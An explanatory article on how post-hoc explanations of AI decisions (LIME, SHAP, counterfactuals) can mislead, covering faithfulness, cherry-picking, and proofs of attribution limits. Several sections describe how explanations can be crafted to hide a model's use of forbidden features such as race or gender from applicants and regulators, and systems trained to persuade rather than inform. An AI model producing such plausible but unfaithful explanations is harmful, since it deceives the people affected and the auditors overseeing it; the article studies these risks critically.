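# Misleading Explanations of AI Decisions

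## What an AI explanation is and how LIME and SHAP produce one

An AI explanation is an account, in words, numbers or pictures, of why an AI system produced a particular result or how it behaves in general. Organisations that use AI to make decisions about people give explanations so that those people, or regulators, can trust or contest the decisions.

A woman applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank refuses because a statistical model gives her a high risk of default. Its letter lists low income, then existing debt, as the factors that counted most against her. She will probably read this list as a record of how the model worked. Often, though, the list comes from a second procedure that the bank ran on the model after the decision, and it may not match what the model did. If the list leaves her with a false belief about the model, it is a misleading explanation, even if nobody at the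 bank intended that. If someone did intend it, the explanation is also deceptive.

Different people want different things from an explanation. The applicant wants to know what she could change, or whether she has grounds for complaint. A doctor wants to know whether to act on a computer's diagnosis. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can check that list against her own medical knowledge. A financial supervisor cares less about any one customer than about whether the model discriminates, or underprices risk, across all of them.

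*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, sorts these needs into two kinds. Developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, which describe how a model behaves overall. Customers need local explanations, which cover a single decision. A good global explanation can be useless to a customer, because a lender's model may rely on income for most applicants and still reject one of them over a recent bankruptcy.

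The people who build the models have their own reasons for using explanations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. About 59% wanted to understand patterns in their data, 53% wanted to find faults in the model, and only 9% mentioned compliance with regulations. The same share that wanted to understand their data, 59%, wanted to enhance trust in the model, which is different from finding out whether it deserves trust.

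### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Some models can be explained without a second procedure. Suppose the bank's entire model were a short list of rules: refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year, refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income, and approve the rest. The bank could print these rules in the letter. A model that people can follow directly is called an interpretable model. Short decision trees are interpretable, and so are generalised additive models, which use a separate curve for each feature (an item of input, such as income or age) and add up the results. Lundberg and Lee wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

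A black box is a model whose workings its user cannot inspect or cannot follow. A bank that licenses a model from a vendor may never see how it works. Other models are too large to follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research on cognitive load which suggests that people can keep track of only about seven rules or nodes, so a decision tree with thousands of branches is a black box to its readers even if the bank publishes every branch. The most common type of model in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, was gradient boosting, at 32% of all uses. Gradient boosting typically adds together the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, which is too many for a person to follow at once, even though each tree is readable.

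A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's decision that a separate procedure produces afterward, without reading it off the model's own workings. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that interpretable models are preferable wherever they are feasible, but that nobody knows how to build many modern systems that way, including large language models, which often leaves post-hoc methods as the only tools available. Because a separate procedure produces the explanation, someone has to check whether it is faithful, meaning that it correctly represents how the model reached its decision.

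Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model gave some output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings led to that output. They note that the US standards institute NIST defines the two words roughly the other way round.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in 2016. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works on any model, because it only submits inputs and collects outputs, without examining the model's internals. LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may still behave simply close to one case, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres.

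1. The software makes several thousand altered copies of her application, each with some of the details changed.
2. It submits every copy to the bank's model and records the score that comes back.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to how closely the copy resembles her real application.
4. It fits a simple linear model to the weighted scores, using only a handful of features. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation: a large one for income means that, among applications like hers, the score moved a lot when income did.

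In symbols, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 \;+\; \Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ is the applicant's real file, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is a simplified description of that copy. The squared bracket measures how far the simple model's score is from the black box's. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ makes errors on copies near the real file count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original and $\sigma$ is a width the user chooses. A copy at distance $\sigma$ counts about 37% as much as an exact match, and one at twice that distance about 2%. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity. In the original paper, a model with more than $K$ features incurs an infinite penalty, so the explanation never lists more than $K$ features.

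Readers see LIME's simplified description of the input, but the model does not use it. For text, LIME records only which words are present or missing. For images, it divides the picture into patches and greys some out. For records such as a patient's file, the software generates altered samples around the patient's own values, according to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026).

Using 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one prediction of a thousand-tree model with LIME in under three seconds on a laptop, though explaining a prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. LIME can also reveal faults in a model. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on examples not used in training. A developer who looked only at that figure would have trusted the classifier,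 but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, the simplified description may be unable to express the real reason. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches will reveal that the tone was responsible. Second, if the black box is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the linear model matches the black box on the altered copies and reporting the result to the user with the explanation.

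### How SHAP works

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members when their contributions depend on one another. Lundberg and Lee treated the features of an input as the team. The winnings are the difference between the score for this case and the baseline, the reference input or inputs against which SHAP measures a prediction. In the simplest arrangement, the baseline is the average over all applicants.

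Suppose the bank's model uses only income and debt, and its score is an estimated risk of default, so a higher score is worse. The average score over all applicants is 0.50. The expected score is 0.70 if only the refused woman's income is known, and 0.60 if only her debt is known. With both known, it is 0.90, her actual score. Her score is 0.40 above the average, and SHAP has to divide that 0.40 between income and debt.

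How much income adds to the prediction depends on whether debt has already been included, so the Shapley rule averages income's contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| Debt, then income | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

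SHAP assigns 0.25 to income and 0.15 to debt, which add up to the 0.40. Her income alone raises the score by 0.20, and her debt alone raises it by 0.10. The remaining 0.10 arises only when the two are combined, and SHAP splits it equally between them.

For any number of features the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

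$F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is a group of them that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds to that score. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two features, it is one half for each possible $S$.

The Shapley value is attractive because Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only explanation of its kind, one that gives each feature a number and adds the numbers up, that meets three conditions. First, the baseline plus the features' numbers must equal the model's actual output. Second, a missing feature must get zero. Third, if someone changes the model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, the feature's number must not fall. LIME in its usual form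 does not meet all three, because its inventors chose the weights and the penalty by rule of thumb. Its coefficients therefore need not add up to the difference between the baseline and the model's output.

The uniqueness theorem fixes how to divide the winnings once $v(S)$ is settled, but it leaves open what it means for a feature to be "unknown". Most models cannot accept a missing value, so in practice the software fills the gap with values from other people's files and averages the results. One version of SHAP, described as widely used in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), draws these values without regard to the features that stay fixed. It may therefore pair an income of £18,000 with somebody else's £900,000 mortgage and have the model score the combination. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats people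 who do not exist, and a dishonest provider can exploit this.

Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because twenty features form more than a million groups and each group needs its own average. Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values by fitting a weighted linear model to altered inputs. This is LIME's procedure with different weights, chosen so that the result is the Shapley value.

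### Counterfactuals, saliency maps and written rationales

LIME and SHAP produce feature attributions, which explain a decision by giving each feature a number for its share in it. Other kinds of explanation look quite different to the recipient.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In one example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 would have been approved with an income of £45,000. They think this kind of explanation may suit laypeople better than a table of technical values. The method is meant to find the smallest change that would reverse the outcome, but Günther and colleagues point out that in practice it uses a heuristic search that is not guaranteed to find it.

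A saliency map marks the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, to which the model's output is most sensitive. Saliency methods typically use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each part of the input changes. Calculating gradients requires access to the model's internals, as *MUPAX* (2025) notes, whereas LIME and SHAP can work without that access.

A written rationale gives the reasons for a decision in ordinary sentences. Large language models readily produce these rationales. Moshkovitz and colleagues classify a model's "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning it writes out before its answer, as a post-hoc explanation.

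### The choices that the explainer makes

Each of these methods has settings. For a loan decision, the lender or its supplier usually chooses them, and the applicant sees only the resulting explanation.

The baseline is the least visible choice. Suppose the bank compares the refused woman only with approved applicants, which is arguably the comparison she cares about. Their average score is 0.20. With her income known the expected score is 0.30, with her debt known it is 0.50, and with both it is 0.90 as before. Income now gets the average of 0.10 and 0.40, which is 0.25 again. Debt gets the average of 0.30 and 0.60, which is 0.45. The main reason for the refusal was her income when she was compared with all applicants, but it is her debt when she is compared with approved ones. Both calculations are correct, and both can come from the same model. A letter that names only the leading factor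 does not let her tell which comparison the bank made. The sample wording that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote from the international association of insurance supervisors has the same problem. It tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%.

LIME's equivalent is the neighbourhood, meaning how far the altered copies stray from the original and how quickly their weight falls with distance. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that a poor choice may capture noise instead of the model's behaviour. Even without noise, the choice can determine how important a feature appears. For example, a model might give a risk of 0.9 to everyone who earns under £30,000 and 0.4 to everyone else. For an applicant who earns £25,000, copies that vary her income by up to £2,000 either way all score 0.9, so the fitted line is flat and income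 gets a coefficient of zero. If the copies vary it by up to £15,000, some cross the threshold and income appears to matter a great deal. The check that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed would not flag the first explanation, because the flat line matches the model on every copy.

Different methods can explain the same model's decision very differently. A counterfactual explanation would show this applicant that an income of £30,000 would have got her the loan, while the narrow version of LIME would show her income as playing no part. Günther and colleagues, summarising earlier tests, write that different explanation algorithms tend to give widely different results. They also list sensitivity to settings as a known problem.

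### Which methods are in common use

Feature attribution is the most common type of explanation in practice. In the 2024 UK survey, 81% of the financial firms that used AI also used some explanation method. The most popular were feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs (72%), and SHAP (64%). More than half of the firms used three or more methods, so many lenders have several possible explanations of a decision to choose from. Among the respondents of Moshkovitz and colleagues, 71% had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques of that type. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts on language-processing systems, of whom eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods. The last two samples are small, but their results fit what researchers assume. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) calls SHAP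 and LIME the two most widely adopted post-hoc techniques, and *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists both among the common methods, along with a counterfactual tool named DiCE and two global techniques.

The systems that need explaining are changing faster than the methods for explaining them. The 2024 survey put foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, at 17% of AI uses. In the next survey by the same two regulators, summarised in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), generative AI made up 56% of all reported systems. The categories and respondents differ, so the two figures do not give a growth rate, but they clearly point to a shift towards generative AI. SHAP and LIME were made for models that turn a row of features into a score. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a finding by Singapore's financial regulator that generative systems generally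 lack established methods of explanation, which leaves the written rationale as the most readily available explanation.

When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked practitioners how they choose an explanation method, 53% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% cited popularity, and 29% cited rigorous research behind the method. Asked about difficulties, 44% said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good.

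## Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness and plausibility are separate properties of an explanation. A faithful explanation correctly represents how the model reached its decision, and a plausible one convinces the person who reads it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use these terms in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on AI that processes language, and complain that most researchers do not state which property they are measuring.

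An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the bank's model refused the woman because her debts are large relative to her income, and suppose it has no data on her job history or her surname. The bank could send her any of these:

| What the letter contains | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your debts come to 60% of your annual income." | Yes | Yes |
| A printout of every tree and threshold in the model | Yes | No |
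| "You have been in your job for only four months." | No | Yes |
| "Your surname has too many letters." | No | No |

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes two extreme cases. In one, the explanation is a copy of all the model's weights, which would be perfectly faithful and would convince nobody. The printout is a version of this. In the other, a developer asks people which features they would use to make the decision themselves, then gives them their own answer as the explanation. It matches their reasoning perfectly and has nothing to do with the model. The letter about her job comes close to this, and she is likely to believe it because most people think a lender should care about steady employment.

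An implausible explanation is hard to interpret. Lyu and colleagues point out that either the explanation is wrong or the model really does work in a strange way. When LIME showed that Ribeiro and colleagues' atheism classifier relied on the word "Posting", the explanation looked absurd, but the fault was in the model. A method built to produce sensible-looking explanations could have hidden the fault.

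### Why a convincing false explanation may be the worst case

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. That belief has legal consequences, and they write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". The loan letters show why, because the woman would phone to complain if the bank blamed her surname but has no reason to if it blames her four months in the job. She may then wait a year and apply again with the same debts.

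Readers' ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility, so they will not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

Explanations that help users make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. In another of their thought experiments, a system highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing and reject those answers, so they do better at their task even though every explanation is false.

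Jacovi and Goldberg still accept some explanations that contain errors. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so it must go wrong on some inputs. Researchers can nearly always find a counterexample, and finding one more proves little. Jacovi and Goldberg want to measure how faithful a method is on particular tasks and kinds of input. LIME might describe the bank's model well for applicants on comfortable incomes and badly for those close to a £30,000 cut-off. A bank that knew this could stop using LIME near the cut-off.

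They left the measure for others to develop. Four years later, Lyu and colleagues reviewed more than 110 explanation methods and found that the field still had no agreed formal definition of faithfulness and that different tests of it gave inconsistent results.

### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons, so researchers test explanations for properties they expect a faithful one to have. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests but did not endorse any of them, and all three have exceptions.

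The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions, and an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption, using sorting algorithms as a counterexample. Two algorithms can put any list into the same order by entirely different steps, so faithful explanations of them would differ.

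According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method fails if it gives different explanations for two nearly identical applicants who were both refused. But even the short list of rules described earlier, which refuses people for a missed payment or for debts above half their income, can violate the assumption. Suppose one applicant missed a payment and has debts of 49% of income, while another missed none and has debts of 51%. The applicants are similar and the bank refuses both, but the true reasons are different.

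The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Feature attributions need something like this to be faithful. Tests that delete the supposedly important features to see whether the decision changes also rely on it. But features often work in combination. In the worked SHAP example, a quarter of the woman's excess risk arose only because she had both low income and high debt.

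Even where an assumption holds, the tests can show that a method is unfaithful but cannot prove that it is faithful, as Lyu and colleagues note. Confidence in a method still reasonably grows with each test it passes.

### Perfect fidelity with the wrong reason

Fidelity is easier to measure. It is how often an explanation's predictions agree with the model's, so it applies to explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as a list of rules. For a black box $B$ and an explanation $E$,

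$$\text{fidelity}(E)=1-\Pr\bigl[E(x)\neq B(x)\bigr],$$

where $x$ is a case drawn at random from the population. A high figure is tempting evidence that the explanation gives the model's reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that even a perfect figure is not enough.

Their proof needs only two features, a permitted one, $x_1$, and a forbidden one, $x_2$. The value of $x_1$ follows a bell curve centred on zero, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, so the two are perfectly correlated. The black box uses only the forbidden feature and outputs "yes" when $x_2 \ge 0$. The explanation uses only the permitted one and predicts "yes" when $x_1 \ge 0$. The two rules therefore always give the same answer, and fidelity is exactly 1. The explanation is still wrong about the reason, since the black box never uses $x_1$.

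Only tests on invented cases, not real ones, could show that this explanation is wrong about the model. For example, for an invented person with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the explanation predicts "yes" but the model outputs "no".

Perfect correlation is rare, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved a more general result. Suppose the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model on a share $L$ of cases. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the share on which the original model disagrees with the best model that avoids the forbidden features. Let $\epsilon_A$ be the extra disagreement that arises when an explanation of this second model must also look acceptable, using the features people expect and no forbidden ones. Then an acceptable-looking explanation of the original model exists that disagrees with it on at most

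$$L + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$$

of cases. With illustrative values of 3%, 2% and 1%, the bound is 8%. A regulator who accepted any explanation with 90% fidelity would accept this one. The danger is greatest when $\epsilon_R$ is small, which happens when the permitted features together almost reveal the forbidden one, as postcode, first name and shopping habits might reveal ethnicity.

Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading if it leads users to trust a model that does not deserve trust, or to distrust one that does. They tested such explanations on people trained in law and criminal justice. The same gap between fidelity and faithfulness can also produce a false accusation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in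 American data. An explanation based on race could match the model's predictions closely and give "because they are black" as the reason for a predicted arrest, although the model does not use race. In Rudin's view, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race.

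Some authors use "fidelity" more broadly. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) considers separately whether a reader could work out the decision from the explanation and how closely the explanation's numbers match those of a trusted method such as SHAP. In the worked example, the SHAP values were 0.25 for income and 0.15 for debt. If a bank reports the 0.25 but changes the 0.15 to zero, a reader can still infer the refusal from income alone, but the match with the original numbers, based on the sum of absolute differences, falls to 1 − 0.15/0.40, or about 63%. This second measure is closer to faithfulness, but only to the extent that the trusted method is itself faithful, and Schneider and colleagues accept that the method may be imperfect.

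### True statements that mislead

The job letter and the wrong-feature proof involve false statements about the model. The definitions are harder to apply when every statement is true.

The simplest way for an explanation to mislead is by omission. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a letter to an applicant can mention only a few of the features a model uses, and that the lender chooses which. Counterfactual explanations favour the features that are easiest to change, so they might conceal that a decision depended largely on race and leave the applicant believing she could have controlled the outcome. Omission can also cause harm without discrimination. If a letter advises an applicant to raise her income, she may move to a better-paid job. The lender may then refuse her again because the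 model also counts length of employment, which the letter left out.

Such a letter is faithful as a list of some of the reasons, but not as the answer to "why was I refused?", which is almost certainly how she will read it. She is misled if she concludes that race played no part. If she forms no view about race, she has missed a truth without coming to believe anything false. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone from a true belief is enough for deception or whether the deceiver must aim to create a false one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on lying, 2008).

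Readers can also misinterpret an explanation that shows everything it is supposed to show. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied systems in which one component selects words from a text and another makes a decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the deciding component provably received nothing else. But the selecting component processes the whole text. In the paper's hypothetical example, a film reviewer calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is short. In the training data, "Iran" is associated with negative reviews even more strongly than "disappointed" is. The selecting component can respond to "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", which it has learned will produce a negative verdict. A reader who sees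 "disappointed" highlighted will think that this word determined the verdict, yet replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have reversed it.

The positions of the highlighted words can even encode the verdict, for instance if a system marks words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. To test this, Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate classifier only these positions. On a set of film reviews, where guessing would score 50%, the classifier scored 69% with highlights from one published design and 54% with those from another. Jacovi and Goldberg add that this shows only that nothing prevented the systems from using positions this way, not that they did.

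Jacovi and Goldberg draw on social psychology to diagnose the problem. When people are told how something happened, they also attribute a purpose to it, as they would if a person had done it. In this case, readers assume that the system first summarised the review and then judged the summary. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require an explanation to be accurate about the causes and to fit the purpose that readers will attribute to it. Their remedy is to let the model decide from the full text first, and then find words that produce the same decision on their own. Readers can correctly take these words as evidence for the decision.

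The remaining hard case is choosing among several true explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, said that several could be valid at once and suggested giving people more than one. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), ten counterfactual algorithms returned widely different explanations for the same person in an Australian credit dataset.

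Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give an invented example. A 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. The bank's software finds that the model would have approved her if she were a man with an income of €28,000, or if she were 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. The first alternative changes two features and the second changes three, so a bank that prefers the fewest changes should report the first, which mentions gender. Reporting the second would be cherry-picking, which Hinns and colleagues define as giving any explanation that is not at the top of the provider's actual ranking.

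But the bank can easily defend its choice by saying that it ranks explanations by total distance, after putting every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. The alternative that leaves gender unchanged is then slightly closer, at 1.025 against 1.044. If the bank had adopted this reasonable rule in advance and in good faith, it would not have cherry-picked, but the woman would still have received the same letter and learned nothing about the role of gender.

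### When a misleading explanation is also deceptive

Those two banks differ in intent, and a misleading explanation is deceptive only when someone intends it to mislead. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) makes a similar distinction between dark patterns, which are designs built to trick users, and explainability pitfalls, which are harmful effects that nobody planned.

The researchers discovered a pitfall in their own study. Participants watched videos of three robots that crossed a field of boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots behaved identically but gave different kinds of explanation. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its actual estimates of the value of each possible action. People with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking, while people without one thought the robot must be intelligent because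 they couldn't understand the numbers. Both groups trusted the numbers too much. The researchers had shown them in good faith, but a company that read the result and added numbers to its product to win trust would be using a dark pattern.

Schneider and colleagues consider why someone might deliberately give a misleading explanation. A lender may hide its use of gender to avoid a lawsuit, or make its explanations vague so that competitors cannot copy its model. The reported decision may also be false. A bank employee who dislikes an applicant could refuse her, claim the model made the decision, and attach an explanation that would support a refusal. An auditor who checked only whether the explanation fitted the reported decision would find nothing wrong.

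Some misleading explanations are neither accidental nor fraudulent. A developer may train a system to produce explanations that people find convincing, without wanting anyone to believe something false. Jacovi and Goldberg regard this as an ethical problem in itself. The user wants to understand the decision, but the system is trained to persuade her of it. This conflict matters most when the decision is wrong.

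An applicant can rarely tell from her letter whether the bank meant to mislead her. Better evidence is when the bank chose its ranking rule and what it did with the explanations it rejected. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes software that automatically discards any explanation revealing the use of information that is illegal in credit scoring. Such a filter is hard to explain as an accident. The practical harm to the applicant is the same whether or not the bank intended to mislead her, so a rule that punished only deception would fail to address much of that harm.

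### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Separate explanations can fail in many ways, so one response is to do without them. Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because such a model is its own explanation.

Rudin calls it a myth that a model simple enough to follow must predict less well, at least for data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, but a model with three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The three-rule model predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and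 for anyone with more than three.

Rudin's next premise is that "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the black box completely, nobody would need the black box. So the explanation must be inaccurate somewhere, and the reader does not know where. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust such an explanation, or the model behind it. Even an explanation that matches the model's predictions can misdescribe how the model makes them, because it can use different features.

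The argument has two further, practical premises. The first is that explanations often leave out too much to be useful. In one example, two saliency maps highlighted almost the same pixels, one as evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it showed a flute. The second is that complicated models make clerical mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1% of the entries on a 130-entry form, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

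Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build, that companies earn less from a model anyone can copy, and that some fields might need a black box, though none of Rudin's own applications has needed one.

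The claim that explanations must be wrong is strongest when applied to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual is a narrower claim, that one change would have reversed one decision. It can be exactly true, but it leaves out information. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that explanations lose information, but they do not conclude that people should stop using them. An explanation that is right 90% of the time could be quite useful if its provider knew which 10% of cases it got wrong.

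The accuracy premise is also weaker for data that isn't in tables. Jacovi and Goldberg compared three two-component designs with ordinary, less transparent models that process the full text, and the two-component designs usually made more errors. The increase was 13% to 22% on IMDB film reviews, and ranged from nothing to about 200% across all the datasets. Moshkovitz and colleagues observed that nobody yet knows how to build an interpretable equivalent of a large language model, so a rule that applies only where an equivalent exists would not cover these models.

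Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against taking the argument at face value, because the claim that a model is inherently interpretable has to be verified by the same tests as post-hoc explanations. Researchers treated attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether they showed the real reasons. The warning applies much less to the three-rule model, because anyone can follow its rules by hand and get the model's answer. But a defendant would still need some assurance that the court's software runs the published rules.

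## Mathematical proofs about what explanations can reveal

A bank can calculate SHAP values exactly and report them honestly, and the woman it turned down may still be unable to tell whether a slightly higher income would help her. Since 2022, several research groups have proved limits of this kind on what a reader can infer from an explanation, even when it is calculated correctly and reported honestly.

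### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a lender's model uses a single feature, $z$, and gives better applicants higher scores. One applicant has $z = 0$, and the lender's baseline is $z = 2$. The lender might be running either of these models:

- Model A outputs $1 + z$ up to $z = 0.5$, then falls in a straight line to 0 at $z = 2$.
- Model B outputs $1 - z/2$.

| $z$ | Model A | Model B |
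|---|---|---|
| 0 (the applicant) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 (the baseline) | 0 | 0 |

When a model has only one feature, SHAP assigns that feature the whole difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's, which is +1 under both models. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for models with gradients, such as neural networks, also assigns it +1. This method moves from the baseline to the applicant in small steps and adds up the changes in the output. Under Model A, the output rises by 1.5 as $z$ decreases from 2 to 0.5, then falls by 0.5 as $z$ decreases to 0, for a total of +1. Under Model B, the output rises steadily by 1.

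Suppose the applicant needs a score of 1.2. Under Model A, she can get it by raising $z$ to 0.2. Under Model B, raising $z$ reduces her score, so she would have to lower it to −0.4. The attribution of +1 correctly measures how far her score is from the baseline's, but she can't tell from it whether to raise or lower $z$.

### Why SHAP can do no better than guessing

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that this problem affects every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

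Completeness is the first of Lundberg and Lee's three conditions, that the baseline plus the features' numbers must equal the model's output. In symbols,

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ is the applicant and $X$ is drawn from the baseline. Linearity means that attributions add up when models do. If a model is a sum of separate parts, one for each feature, then each feature gets the number that its own part would get alone.

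For such a model, the two properties fix the attribution for feature $j$ at $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$. This depends only on the output of $f_j$ at the applicant's own value and its average over the baseline, not on how $f_j$ behaves just to either side of that value, which is what she needs to know. If the class of possible models is rich enough, it contains one model that bends upwards there and another that bends downwards, both with the same attribution.

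Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's problem as a hypothesis test. The reader has to choose between two claims, for instance "a small increase in this feature raises the score" and "a small increase lowers it". She may use any rule she likes for turning the attribution into a verdict. Sensitivity is the probability that her rule correctly detects a rise, and specificity is the probability that it correctly detects a fall, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the attribution and guesses "rise" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that, for any complete and linear method and a moderately rich class of models, every rule satisfies

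$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Neural networks are easily rich enough. The two-model example shows the core of the argument. Models A and B have the same attribution, so any rule must answer "rise" with the same probability $p$ for both. The rule is therefore right about Model A with probability $p$ and about Model B with probability $1-p$.

The result extends to other uses of attributions, such as advising people how to change a decision and checking whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore. For example, suppose Model C outputs 1 until $z = 1$ and then falls to 0 at $z = 2$. Its attribution is also +1, although the applicant could change $z$ by anything up to 1 without affecting her score. Bilodeau and colleagues found that conclusions drawn from attributions can be wrong at least a quarter of the time, even for simple polynomial models.

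Because the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether such failures occur in practice. On eight datasets, the standard methods too often did little better than guessing. These results suggest that the problem is not limited to invented functions, although eight datasets cannot establish how often it occurs in general.

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a positive result. Anyone who can run the model and state the question precisely can answer it by trying the changes of interest and looking at the outputs. In the example, running the lender's model at $z = 0$ and $z = 0.1$ is enough to distinguish Model A from Model B. Questions about a whole neighbourhood of inputs need more runs, and they give a figure of about 20,000. A bank could run its model that many times, but the applicant usually cannot run it at all.

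### When an explanation is informative

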